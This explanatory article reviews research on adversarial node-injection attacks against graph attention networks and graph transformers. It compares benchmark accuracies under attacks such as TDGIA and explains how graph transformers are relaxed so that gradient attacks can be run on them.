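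*Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi et al., 2023) uses a model of this kind to show that attention can cope with bad links if the features are clear enough. If the class means are much further apart than the standard deviation, some attention mechanism can tell links within a class from links between classes with high probability. No attention mechanism can do this if the means are close together compared with the standard deviation. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a node's feature almost always reveals its class. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, it reveals very little, so attention cannot reliably recognise a bad link.

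Attention helps most when a node's links carry almost no information about its class, which happens when $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal. A simple graph convolution then mixes the two classes together. *Graph Attention Retrospective* explains that attention can do strictly better than a GCN in this case if the features are clear, because it can essentially ignore the noisy links.

The theorem assumes that features come from the class distributions, but an attacker can choose them. This may not help the attacker much in the model with one feature, because a node that looks like the target's class also sends a message that supports the correct classification. Real nodes have many features, so an attacker can use some to attract attention and others to cause a misclassification. The theorem also shows only that a suitable attention mechanism exists, not that training on a clean graph will produce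 it.

Information about the links could help a model recognise bad ones. *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (2022) studies attention that reads a feature of each link, such as how often two users interact. When these features are clean, attention can separate good links from bad ones and do better than a simple convolution. When they are noisy, most of the attention weights are equal up to a constant factor, and attention is no better than the convolution at classifying every node correctly. An attacker who controls one end of a link may be able to fake some of its features, for example by making a new account interact with the target as often as a real friend would, though the link's age would be harder to fake.

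Researchers have proved little about GAT's advantage over networks without attention, even when the false links are random. In *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs*, Laha, Liu and Austern (2026) note that rigorous guarantees are scarce and address part of the gap for predicting a number at each node of a graph with random false links. A guarantee against injected nodes would have to cover links and features that an attacker chose after seeing the model's attention weights.

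## How do graph attention networks fare in injection experiments?

In direct tests, GAT is not consistently stronger or weaker than GCN. The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* has the broadest comparison, covering five graphs. With the same normalisation added to both models, GAT scored clearly higher than GCN on Flickr and slightly higher on Reddit. It scored lower on Cora, and on AMiner the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Neither model made the top ten on the fifth graph.

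### A small drop on Reddit

The benchmark's Reddit graph has 232,965 nodes with an average of about 100 links. The attacker may inject 1,500 nodes with up to 200 links each, which adds 0.6% to the nodes and at most 2.6% to the edges. These results are for TDGIA attacks designed on a GCN surrogate and then transferred to each victim. The last column covers the test group with the fewest links, about 29 per node.

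| Model | All test nodes | Nodes with few links |
|---|---|---|
| GIN with layer normalisation | 96.7% → 95.9% | 92.2% → 89.6% |
| GAT with layer normalisation | 94.2% → 93.7% | 88.0% → 84.2% |
| GCN with layer normalisation | 95.7% → 91.1% | 90.2% → 80.8% |
| GraphSAGE, plain | 95.2% → 86.0% | 90.0% → 71.0% |

GIN was 2.5 points more accurate than GAT before the attack and 2.2 points more accurate after it. GAT lost the least accuracy of the four models, 0.4 points across all test nodes. Its lower starting accuracy may be related to its smaller size, since on this graph it had two hidden layers of width 64, while the other three models had three of width 128. Fewer layers also shorten the distance over which an injected node can influence others, so the small drop may not be due to attention alone.

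GAT's lead over GCN also depends on the attack. Under the four attacks other than TDGIA, including random injection, GCN kept between 95.2% and 95.6% and GAT between 93.8% and 93.9%. TDGIA chooses its targets with a formula based on how GCN and averaging networks such as GraphSAGE weigh messages, and it damaged GCN and GraphSAGE more than any other model in the table.

Almost all the damage was to nodes with few links. In the best-connected group, with about 151 links per node, each of the four models lost less than 0.1 points.

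The benchmark's error bars understate the uncertainty in all these comparisons. Zheng and colleagues repeated each attack ten times, but nearly every model has the same accuracy without an attack in every repeat. They therefore seem to have trained each model only once, and retraining could change gaps of one or two percentage points.

### Attention or layer normalisation?

The benchmark applies layer normalisation to the input and after every layer except the last. This gives each node's features a common mean and spread, so an attacker cannot draw more attention to an injected node by multiplying all its features by ten. A GAT with normalisation could therefore resist injection for reasons unrelated to how it weighs neighbours.

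Plain GAT appears in the published top ten only for Flickr, a network of online images, and AMiner, the citation network from the KDD Cup contest. If the researchers ran a model on a graph and it is missing from that graph's top ten, it scored below tenth place. The next table gives the weighted score over all test nodes, in which a model's worst result has a weight of 67%.

| Graph and budget | GAT, plain | GAT, normalised | GCN, normalised | GIN, normalised | GraphSAGE, normalised |
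|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 60 nodes with 20 links | Under 64.8 | Under 64.8 | 64.8 | 68.6 | Under 64.8 |
| Citeseer, 90 nodes with 20 links | Under 49.8 | Under 49.8 | Under 49.8 | 53.7 | Under 49.8 |
| Flickr, 600 nodes with 100 links | 44.0 | 47.8 | Under 42.5 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Reddit, 1,500 nodes with 200 links | Under 87.0 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 96.1 | Under 87.0 |
| AMiner, 1,500 nodes with 100 links | 59.4 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 61.0 | Under 59.4 |

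On Reddit, normalisation raised GAT's score by at least 6.8 points, while the gap between the normalised GAT and GCN was only 1.3. Plain GraphSAGE, which has no attention, scored 88.5, higher than plain GAT. Most of GAT's resistance on Reddit therefore seems to come from normalisation.

On Flickr, normalisation also reduced the damage from one attack, PGD. Plain GAT fell from 50.1% to 42.9%, while the normalised version fell from 51.7% to 50.6%. GraphSAGE lost 7.5 points without normalisation and none with it.

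But normalisation doesn't help GAT against every attack. Under SPEIT, the winning attack from the KDD Cup contest, plain GAT had 49.9% accuracy on Flickr and the normalised version had 46.4%. TDGIA raised plain GAT's accuracy on Flickr from 50.1% to 52.5%. This means the attack transferred badly, so the result is poor evidence that GAT is robust.

Zheng and colleagues observe that plain GAT and GIN generally do better than the other plain models on several graphs, and suggest this might be because they are more expressive, meaning they can represent a wider range of functions. GAT's scores on AMiner fit the observation, since it was the only one of the seven standard models to reach the top ten there without a defence. On Flickr, though, it beat plain GraphSAGE by just 0.1 points, and on Reddit it scored lower than GraphSAGE.

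### GAT's weakness on AMiner

The results on AMiner include a weakness that is not visible in the overall scores. The table splits the TDGIA results on AMiner by the test nodes' average number of links. The attacker could inject 500 nodes for each of the three groups and 1,500 for the full set, with up to 100 links per injected node.

| Test nodes | GAT, plain | GAT, normalised | GCN, normalised | GIN, normalised |
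|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 links | 59.9% → 42.4% | 60.8% → 43.9% | 58.1% → 53.5% | 56.8% → 51.1% |
| About 5 links | 68.4% → 62.5% | 69.0% → 61.8% | 67.0% → 66.8% | 66.3% → 64.5% |
| About 13 links | 75.8% → 75.0% | 75.6% → 75.2% | 73.5% → 73.4% | 73.7% → 72.9% |
| All test nodes | 68.0% → 56.6% | 68.5% → 59.7% | 66.2% → 60.4% | 65.6% → 59.6% |

Normalised GAT was more accurate than GCN and GIN in every group without an attack, but under attack it kept that lead only where nodes had many links. Among the papers with about two links, it lost almost 17 points of accuracy, compared with fewer than 5 for GCN and 6 for GIN. The budget for that group allows at most 50,000 new links for about 66,000 targets, or fewer than one per target.

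Normalisation didn't fix this. It improved GAT by only 1.5 points in the group with the fewest links and made it slightly worse in the middle group.

The ranking is much less certain on the full test set. Plain GAT's 56.6% has a standard deviation of 6.8 points over the ten repeats. The standard deviations for the normalised GAT and GCN are about 1.5 points each, larger than the 0.7-point gap between them. Results vary less within each group. In the group with the fewest links, the standard deviation is at most 0.5 points, so GAT's weakness there isn't an accident of one attack run.

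Random fake nodes were much less harmful. Among the least-connected papers, they lowered the normalised GAT's accuracy by 2.0 points and GCN's by 0.4, which left GAT slightly ahead, at 58.8% to 57.8%. An operator who tested only random injection would pick GAT for this graph, but GAT would be the less accurate model if someone attacked the least-connected nodes with TDGIA.

### Why the number of links per fake node may matter

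GCN's weighting rule suggests an explanation, although none of these experiments tests it directly. A GCN gives less weight to a sender with many links, while first-layer attention in a GAT ignores the sender's link count. The weight of an injected node relative to that of a genuine neighbour is

$$\frac{w_{\text{injected}}}{w_{\text{genuine}}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_{\text{genuine}}}{\tilde d_{\text{injected}}}},$$

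where $\tilde d$ is again the degree with the self-loop. In the worked example, the injected node's message weighed 2.2 times as much as a genuine neighbour's. On AMiner, an injected node that uses all 100 links competes with neighbours that have about nine on average. The ratio drops to 0.31, so the GCN discounts the fake node by more than two thirds. A GAT that spreads its attention evenly would not discount it at all.

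On this account, GAT should withstand attacks better than GCN when each fake node has one or two links, and worse when each has very many. Several results fit this prediction. When AFGSM injected ten nodes with 20 links in total, GAT kept more accuracy than GCN on three of four graphs. On Reddit, where genuine nodes have about 100 links, a GCN still gives a fake node with 200 links 71% of a genuine neighbour's weight, and TDGIA hurt the GCN there more than it hurt GAT.

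Flickr fits this explanation less well. The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.33, which should have protected the GCN, yet the normalised GCN missed the top ten and the normalised GAT came second. GIN doesn't fit well either, because it adds up messages without down-weighting any of them, yet on AMiner's least-connected papers it lost only a third as much accuracy as GAT. GAT may have given the injected nodes more than an equal share of attention, but the benchmark doesn't report attention weights.

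A cleaner test would fix the total number of new links, vary the number of injected nodes that share them, and attack both models each time.

### Attention can learn to ignore the fake nodes

GAT's weakness on AMiner comes from what it learned, not from its formula. Zheng and colleagues also trained GAT while injecting fake nodes into the training graph. With this adversarial training, its accuracy on the least-connected papers was 59.7% without an attack and 59.5% under TDGIA, compared with 42.4% under attack without such training. On all test nodes, the adversarially trained model kept 67.7% accuracy, the highest figure in the AMiner table.

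Other architectures didn't benefit as reliably. TAGCN, a GCN variant that combines information from nodes at several distances in each layer, still fell from 59.6% to 49.6% on the same group after the same kind of training. With adversarial training, GAT ranked first on Citeseer and AMiner and second on Cora. Its accuracy under TDGIA was 84.6% on Cora and 73.9% on Citeseer, within about a point of its accuracy without an attack. It was not in the top ten on Flickr or Reddit, so the benefit may not extend to every graph.

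These results fit the idea that a GAT trained on a clean graph doesn't learn to ignore fake nodes, because the graph contains none. However, the attacks still used a GCN surrogate. An attacker who designed nodes against the retrained GAT might find some that it hadn't learned to ignore.

### How much does a GCN surrogate bias the comparison?

Every benchmark attack that optimises features uses a GCN as its surrogate model. Zheng and colleagues chose GCN because the TDGIA study by Zou and colleagues found that GCN surrogates generally produce stronger attacks. This choice probably makes GAT look more robust relative to GCN than it is, because the attacker adapts the fake nodes to GCN.

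GAT's smaller drop on Reddit could be due partly to an attack that suits GCN better. On AMiner's least-connected nodes, GAT lost more than GCN even though the attack was designed on a GCN, so the choice of surrogate is unlikely to explain that result. An attack designed on GAT could have damaged GAT even more.

The surrogate tests by Zou and colleagues can't measure this bias, because they combine twelve contest defences into one score, and the surrogate that is best on average may not be the best for attacking GAT.

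In the most direct estimate of the surrogate's effect, Jain and Dutta switched to a GAT surrogate, and the GAT victim's accuracy on Cora fell by only another 1.3 points. Their attack was already very strong, though, and a weaker one might depend more on the surrogate.

An attack that queries its victim directly avoids the problem of relying on a GCN surrogate, but the results are still mixed. In the 2026 tests of TIRBA, with one link per injected node, GAT's error rate rose less than GCN's on Cora and Citeseer, as the link-count explanation predicts, but more on PubMed.

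### Two studies that don't isolate GAT, and GATv2

TDGIA's original experiments include no result for GAT. Zou and colleagues attacked seven models on Reddit and ogbn-arxiv: GCN, SGC, TAGCN, GraphSAGE, GIN, APPNP and RobustGCN, a GCN variant designed to resist attacks. All seven lost accuracy steadily as the number of injected nodes grew. At 2,000 nodes, or about four new links per target, several models, including GraphSAGE, fell below 10% accuracy. The benchmark's budget on Reddit also allows about four links per target, but GAT and GCN with normalisation both stayed above 90% there. Accuracy at a given number of links per target therefore doesn't carry over from one graph and set of models to another.

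Zheng and colleagues found that changing the attack budget made attacks stronger or weaker but left the ranking of models nearly the same. If that holds for GAT and GCN, a different budget of the same general kind would probably not change which one does better on a given graph. The finding is weaker evidence about much larger changes in the number of links per fake node.

Chen and colleagues attacked GAT, GCN and GraphSAGE, using a three-layer GCN as the surrogate. Their main tables give the accuracy of the best model in each category of defence, so they don't show how GAT did. When they aimed PGD at chosen targets in the Reddit graph, average accuracy over their 38 models fell from 95.5% to 62.7%, and to 57.0% when the attack also preserved homophily. GAT's 93.7% on Reddit in the benchmark was measured under an attack spread over about 70,000 nodes, so it is weak evidence that GAT would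 protect a few particular accounts.

GATv2 is not among the benchmark's seven standard models or the victim models named by Zou and colleagues or Chen and colleagues. GAT's results can't be assumed to apply to GATv2, and GATv2's advantage in the tests by Brody and colleagues was only against random false edges. GAT also did well against random fake nodes on AMiner, but designed ones lowered its score by 17 points.

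## How does an injected node reach a graph transformer's prediction?

In a GAT with two layers, an injected node can affect only the genuine nodes within two links of it. In a graph transformer, it can affect any node, because every node can attend to every other node in a single layer, linked or not. Most graph transformers also give each node extra inputs calculated from the graph's structure, and adding a node can change those inputs. The attacker therefore has more ways to influence a prediction, though some of them have little effect.

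### Attention to the whole graph

Graph transformers take self-attention from language models, where each word in a text can attend to all the others. A standard attention head computes

$$w_{ij}=\frac{(W_q h_i)\cdot(W_k h_j)}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in V}\exp(w_{ik})},\qquad h_i'=\sum_{j\in V}\alpha_{ij}\,W_v h_j.$$

The learned matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn a node's representation into a query, a key and a value. The score $w_{ij}$ is high when the query of node $i$ and the key of node $j$ point in similar directions, and dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps scores moderate when the representations have many dimensions. $V$ is the set of all nodes, including injected ones. A GAT also applies a softmax and takes a weighted sum, but only over the neighbours $N(i)$.

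*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) describes a transformer as a GNN on a graph where every node is linked to every other, and a GAT as a transformer in which each node attends only to its neighbours. Joshi writes the GAT score as a dot product, which simplifies the original formula but doesn't change which nodes can attend to each other.

The injected node reaches more nodes in a transformer than in a GAT, but it gets a smaller share of the attention at each one. The political retweet trees have 131 nodes on average. In a tree of that size, if the genuine nodes all have a score of 0 and the injected node has a score of 3, the injected node gets 13% of the attention at each of the 131 genuine nodes. In the GAT example, the same score gave it 80%, but only at one target, which divided its attention among six nodes.

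The attention formula doesn't use the links, so an injected node's influence through attention doesn't depend on where the attacker attaches it. Limiting the node's links also doesn't limit how many nodes it reaches this way. For the same reason, a transformer needs another source of information about the graph's structure. Most use positional encodings, which describe each node's position in the graph with numbers computed from the links.

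Comparing all pairs of nodes also takes a lot of memory. On the ogbn-arxiv citation network, one attention head would need about 29 billion weights. *Scaling Graph Transformers* (Dimitrov, 2025) lists three of the models below as running out of memory on that graph. Foth and colleagues therefore tested injection on retweet trees instead of the large citation networks common in earlier work.

### Which routes exist in which model

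An injected node can receive attention directly, change the positional encodings of genuine nodes, send messages along links, and contribute to the pooled representation of the whole graph. The table shows where these routes exist in the five transformers that Foth and colleagues attacked. The last column gives the pooling they used for the retweet trees.

| Model | Attention from unlinked nodes | Encodings that a new node can change | Message passing | Pooling |
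|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Yes, adjusted for distance | Degrees, shortest paths | No | Virtual node |
| SAN | Yes, with a separate share | Laplacian eigenvectors | Separate attention to neighbours | Sum or average |
| GRIT | Yes | Random-walk probabilities, degrees | No | Sum or average |
| GPS | Yes | Laplacian eigenvectors | Yes, in every layer | Sum |
| Polynormer | Yes, in the later layers | None | GAT layers first | Sum |

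Pooling matters only when the model classifies whole graphs. If the model sums the node representations, an injected node adds its full representation, however large the tree is. If the model averages them, a node injected into a tree of 131 nodes has a weight of 1/132, and it would change nothing at this step if its representation equaled the average of the others.

### Graphormer and a shortened path

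Ying, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?*, introduced Graphormer. It gives a node a learned vector for its number of links and adds this vector to the node's features. It also adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the shortest path between the two nodes:

$$h_i^{(0)}=x_i+z_{\deg(i)},\qquad \hat w_{ij}=w_{ij}+b_{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)}.$$

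If the learned numbers $b$ fall with distance, nodes attend more to nearby nodes. An injected node that creates a shortcut between two genuine nodes can then make them attend to each other more, even if its own message is harmless.

For example, suppose seven genuine nodes form a chain, all feature scores $w_{ij}$ are 0, and $b$ falls by 0.5 with each link of distance. The ends of the chain are six links apart, so the first node gives the last one 2% of its attention. The attacker now adds a node linked to both ends. This shortens the distance between the ends from six links to two, so the first node now gives 10% of its attention to the last node and 17% to the injected node. Two other pairs of genuine nodes move from five links apart to three, and both end nodes now have two links instead of one, which changes their degree vectors.

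An injected node can create this shortcut only if it has at least two links. In a retweet tree, an added account has only one link, so it can't lie on a path between two genuine accounts. It changes the degree of the account it attaches to, but not the distances between genuine accounts.

For graph classification, Graphormer adds a virtual node that attends to all the others and uses its final representation to represent the whole graph. The learned number $b$ has a separate value for pairs that include the virtual node. An injected account can therefore affect the graph's representation in one step from anywhere in the tree, with no penalty for being far from the story.

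### SAN and Laplacian encodings

SAN (Spectral Attention Network), from *Rethinking Graph Transformers with Spectral Attention* (2021), calculates attention to neighbours and to unlinked nodes separately. Each group has its own learned queries and keys and its own softmax. Neighbours, including the node itself, share $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the attention and all other nodes share $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. The developer sets $\gamma$ for each task.

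Foth and colleagues searched for settings that worked well on clean data, which gave a $\gamma$ of 0.014 for the political trees and 0.004 for the celebrity trees. Unlinked nodes therefore shared only 1.4% and 0.4% of each node's attention, so an injected node could barely influence distant nodes through direct attention. This may partly explain why SAN withstood injection better than the other transformers.

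Its positional encodings can still carry a change across the whole graph. They come from the normalised Laplacian,

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2},$$

where $D$ holds the nodes' degrees. Each eigenvector of $L$ gives one number per node. SAN takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which vary slowly across the graph, so that nearby nodes usually get similar numbers. A small transformer turns these numbers into the encoding.

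In a connected graph with $m$ links, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives node $i$ the value $\sqrt{d_i/2m}$, where $d_i$ is the node's number of links. Adding one account to a tree with 131 nodes raises $m$ from 130 to 131, so the value for every genuine account that still has a single link falls from 0.0620 to 0.0618. This tiny shift affects the entire tree. The other eigenvectors can change more, especially when their eigenvalues are close together.

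### GRIT and random walks

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Inductive Biases in Transformers without Message Passing*, based GRIT (Graph Inductive Bias Transformer) on random walks. The matrix $M=D^{-1}A$ gives the probability of moving from one node to another by following a randomly chosen link. Each pair of nodes receives the list

$$P_{ij}=[\,I,\;M,\;M^2,\;\dots,\;M^{K-1}\,]_{ij},$$

which contains the probabilities of getting from $i$ to $j$ in 0, 1, 2 and more steps.

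In the worked example, the target has four neighbours with nine links each, so a random walk from the target returns after two steps with probability $4\times\frac14\times\frac19$, or 11%. If the attacker adds a node linked only to the target, a walk that steps onto it must come straight back, which raises the probability to $4\times\frac15\times\frac19+\frac15$, or 29%. GRIT uses these return probabilities as part of the target's own input, so one fake node changes that input a lot. The probabilities for pairs of nodes far from the target don't change, because GRIT uses only walks of limited length.

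GRIT attends to all nodes and has no separate message passing. Its attention scores combine the two nodes' representations with the encoding for the pair, a design partly based on GATv2. Ma, Lin and colleagues prove that a small network applied to the walk probabilities can approximate shortest-path distances or an average over neighbours. GRIT can therefore learn to behave much like a message-passing network if that suits the training data. It also scales each node's representation by the node's degree in every layer, so an added link can change the result through the degrees as well as through the pair encodings.

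### GPS and Polynormer

Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues (2022), in *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer*, designed GPS as a framework with interchangeable parts. Each layer runs message passing and global attention side by side and combines the results:

$$H^{(\ell+1)}=\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{MPNN}(H^{(\ell)},A)+\mathrm{GlobalAttn}(H^{(\ell)})\big).$$

MPNN is a message-passing network, and MLP is an ordinary network applied to each node. In one layer, an injected node can affect its neighbours through its links and all other nodes through attention. In the next layer, each of those nodes can pass the effect to its own neighbours.

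The version of GPS that Foth and colleagues attacked uses full attention, Laplacian encodings and GatedGCN, a message-passing network that learns how much of each neighbour's message to let through. The GPS framework also allows sparse attention, in which a node attends to only some of the others, and Dimitrov classifies GPS as a sparse-attention model.

*Polynormer* (2024) describes a model that begins with local attention layers, using GAT's mechanism, and continues with global ones. It has no positional encodings. An injected node can affect the links' contribution only through the GAT layers, since the global layers don't use links. Their attention also avoids the softmax:

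$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\sigma(q_i)\cdot\sigma(k_j)}{\sum_{l\in V}\sigma(q_i)\cdot\sigma(k_l)},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key, and $\sigma$ here is the sigmoid function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. This lets the model reorder the calculation and avoid storing a weight for every pair of nodes.

Polynormer's formula also limits how much attention an extreme node can attract. If every number in the genuine nodes' keys becomes 0.5, the numbers in an injected node's key can reach at most 1, giving it at most twice the weight of a genuine node. Among 131 genuine nodes, that is 1.5% of the attention. With a softmax, a node with a high enough score would get almost all of it. The cap doesn't make Polynormer safe, because it doesn't limit the size of the injected node's message, and the node has already influenced its surroundings through the GAT layers.

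### Why ordinary gradient attacks fail

Foth and colleagues built their attacks on PRBCD, a gradient method that gives each possible link a probability between 0 and 1. It adjusts these probabilities in random blocks, then draws whole links from them. A GCN can process a link with a probability of 0.3 by multiplying the message by 0.3, but several parts of a graph transformer can't handle fractional links.

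Graphormer looks up a vector for each whole number of links, so it has no entry for a node with 4.3 links. It also has no natural distance for a path that exists with a probability of 30%. SAN treats each pair of nodes as either linked or unlinked, and switching a pair from one to the other makes the output jump.

Laplacian encodings cause a different difficulty. The Laplacian changes smoothly with the links, but its eigenvectors may not. An eigenvector is equally valid with its sign reversed, and when two eigenvalues are equal, there are infinitely many valid choices. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) are both eigenvectors of the 2 × 2 identity matrix. After a tiny increase in one diagonal entry, only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain valid. A program that had chosen (0.71, 0.71) would then jump to a different eigenvector, and the jump gives the attacker no usable gradient.

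The solution is to run the search on a relaxed version of the model that accepts fractional links. Foth and colleagues set out three principles for this relaxed model. It must give the same predictions as the original on any ordinary graph, or the attacker would be optimising against the wrong model. Its output must change continuously between graphs and have a gradient almost everywhere, though isolated corners are acceptable, as in the ReLU function that many neural networks use. It also mustn't take much more time or memory than the original.

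The relaxed model only guides the search. After 125 steps, Foth and colleagues draw 20 ordinary graphs from the probabilities, test them on the original transformer, and keep the most damaging one. A poor relaxation can therefore weaken the attack, but it can't produce a false success.

### Fractional distances

When a node's degree is fractional, the relaxed Graphormer mixes the vectors for the two nearest whole degrees. A node with 4.3 links receives 70% of the vector for four links and 30% of the vector for five.

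An unlikely link shouldn't shorten the distance between two nodes much, so Foth and colleagues give each link a length of 1 divided by its probability. A certain link has length 1, a link with probability 0.25 has length 4, and an impossible link has infinite length. The program finds the shortest path using these lengths, and if the result lies between two whole numbers, it mixes the values of $b$ for those two numbers.

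The next table applies this to the seven-node chain, with the injected node's two links equally probable. The distance is between the ends of the chain.

| Probability of each new link | Length through the injected node | Distance used | Value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6 | −3 |

At any probability below one third, such as 0.2, the route through the injected node is longer than the original chain, so it has no effect. A small increase within that range changes nothing, so the gradient from this pair is zero and gives the attack no signal that a stronger link would create a shortcut.

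A similar flat region affects the injected node's own distances. *Shortest Path Networks for Graph Property Prediction* (2022) notes that Graphormer uses one value of $b$ for all distances at or above a set maximum. In Foth and colleagues' model for the celebrity trees, this maximum was eight links. A candidate whose only link has a probability below one eighth is beyond the maximum, so the distance term does not favor it.

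### The log-probability term

For attention limited to neighbours, the relaxed model adds the logarithm of the link's probability $p_{ij}$ to the attention score:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}+\log p_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(w_{ik}+\log p_{ik})}=\frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

Since $e^{\log p}=p$, adding $\log p to a node's score multiplies its weight before normalisation by $p$. A link with probability 1 adds $\log 1=0$, so the score doesn't change, while a link with probability 0 removes the node from the sum.

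With the scores from the earlier GAT example, the injected node receives 80% of the attention if the link is certain, 67% if its probability is 0.5, 29% at 0.1 and 4% at 0.01. Unlike the distance term, this term gives a useful gradient even when the link is very unlikely. Foth and colleagues keep probabilities at or above $10^{-9}$ because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

SAN uses the term twice, with the probability that a link exists for attention to neighbours and the probability that no link exists for attention to unlinked nodes. The term also works for Polynormer's GAT layers, so an attack on an ordinary GAT could use it too. In GPS, the relaxed GatedGCN multiplies each neighbour's gate by the link's probability.

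For Laplacian encodings, Foth and colleagues avoid recalculating the eigenvectors and estimate how a small change $\delta L$ would shift each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and eigenvector $u_i$:

$$\delta\lambda_i\approx u_i^{\top}\,\delta L\,u_i,\qquad \delta u_i\approx\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{u_j^{\top}\,\delta L\,u_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,u_j.$$

Close eigenvalues cause trouble because they make the denominator small. If they are equal, the method first picks valid eigenvectors that fit the planned change, then leaves out the term. Another approach is to push equal eigenvalues slightly apart without changing the eigenvectors, then calculate the gradient directly. The two approaches worked about equally well. GRIT needed no special treatment because its random-walk probabilities and degree scaling already work with fractional links.

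### Injecting accounts from other trees

In the fake-news attack, the candidates for injection are the accounts in all the other trees of the dataset, without their original links. The political dataset has 314 trees, which gives about 41,000 candidates. The program adds them to the attacked tree as isolated nodes, so that the initial matrix is

$$\hat A=\begin{bmatrix}A&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The search then raises the probabilities of links between candidates and genuine accounts. At the end, the program deletes every candidate that isn't connected to the tree.

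An average political tree has more than five million possible links to candidates, and the attack searches a random block of 1,000 at a time. A small block also limits how many candidates the transformer processes at once. Foth and colleagues leave out links between candidates when there are many candidates, because the search would otherwise use most of its budget joining isolated candidates together.

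Global attention creates a further problem. It ignores links, so a candidate with a link probability of 0.01 would receive as much attention as a genuine account. The relaxed model therefore needs the probability that a node belongs to the graph at all. Foth and colleagues approximate it by starting with $p_i=1$ for every node and repeating

$$p_i^{(t+1)}=1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\big(1-\tilde A_{ij}\,p_j^{(t)}\big),$$

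where $\tilde A_{ij}$ is the probability of the link. The product is the chance that none of a node's links connects it to the graph, if the links are independent.

Suppose that injected node $a$ has a link to a genuine node with probability 0.6, and injected node $b$ has a link only to $a$, with probability 0.5. The genuine node belongs to the graph with certainty. In the first round, $p_a=1-(1-0.6)(1-0.5)=0.8$ and $p_b=0.5\times1=0.5$. Further rounds give:

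| Round | Node $a$ | Node $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| True probability | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The result stays slightly too high because the formula counts the link to $b$ as a second way for $a$ to reach the graph, although $b$ can reach it only through $a$. The error can be much larger. If $a$ and $b$ are linked with probability 1 and $a$ is linked to the graph with probability 0.01, the formula keeps both nodes at probability 1 in every round, although the true value is 0.01.

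Foth and colleagues suggest two to five rounds, depending on how long the attacker expects the chains of injected nodes to be. When the search leaves out links between candidates, these chains can't form, and one round gives the exact probability for independent links.

The relaxed model weights each node's contribution to graph pooling by this probability, $p_j$, and adds $\log p_j$ to every attention score that node $j$ receives. The outputs of GPS and Polynormer therefore change smoothly with a candidate node's probability, even though their global attention doesn't depend on the links.

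### Which relaxation matters most?

Foth and colleagues tested the relaxations separately on three of the transformers. The table shows accuracy under an attack budget of 10% of the edges, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. "Other terms" are the relaxed encodings and, for SAN, the relaxed attention to neighbours and unlinked nodes.

| Model and trees | No attack | Random | Other terms only | Node probability only | Both |
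|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer, political | 92.0% | 85.0% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Graphormer, celebrity | 98.0% | 61.5% | 53.5% | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| GRIT, political | 98.0% | 76.0% | 54.5% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| GRIT, celebrity | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| SAN, political | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 83.5% |
| SAN, celebrity | 98.0% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 89.5% | 91.5% |

Node probability alone matched or beat the full combination in five of the six cases and was half a point behind in the sixth. Foth and colleagues conclude that node probability is usually enough for a strong attack. SAN on the celebrity trees is an exception, because the random baseline did more damage there than any gradient attack. On the political trees, adding the other terms weakened the attack on SAN, perhaps because the approximated eigenvectors add noise to the gradient.

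The formula for node probability suggests that these attacks get their strength mainly from the choice of account to add, whose features enter through attention and pooling. While a candidate's link probabilities are small, raising any one of them by 0.01 raises $p_j$ by about 0.01, whichever genuine account the link leads to. The gradient therefore shows which account to add but gives almost no information about where to attach it. Choosing the best of 20 sampled graphs may still favour some positions over others.

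Positions might matter more in graphs where injected nodes can have several links and create shortcuts. Foth and colleagues didn't test this, but they changed existing edges in the artificial graphs with six clusters, where node probability plays no part. With a budget of 1% of the edges, GRIT's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 44.1% when the attack used gradients through both the random-walk encodings and the degrees. It fell to 49.5% with the degree gradients alone, which take less computation, and to 69.1% with the random baseline.

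## Are graph transformers more resistant than GAT, GATv2 and GCN?

Graph transformers have not proved more resistant to node injection than simpler networks, and in some tests they did much worse. Most of the evidence comes from Foth and colleagues, who attacked five transformers using each model's own gradients. An early version of that work, *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024), covered three of the five and found a GCN considerably more robust than the transformers on retweet trees. Foth and colleagues attacked GAT and GATv2 only by changing existing edges, so their results can't show how either compares with a transformer under injection.

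### The datasets and the models

The experiments cover three tasks. On CLUSTER, a collection of artificial graphs, the model sorts nodes into six clusters and the attacker changes edges. On Reddit Threads, the model classifies whole discussion threads, and the attacker again changes edges. The attacker injects nodes only in the third task, which uses two collections of retweet trees.

| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Attack | Models attacked |
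|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUSTER | 12,000 | 117 | Edge changes | Five transformers, GPS-GCN, GCN, GAT, GATv2 |
| Reddit Threads | 203,088 | 24 | Edge changes | Graphormer, SAN, GRIT, GPS, GCN |
| Political retweet trees | 314 | 131 | Node injection | Five transformers, GCN |
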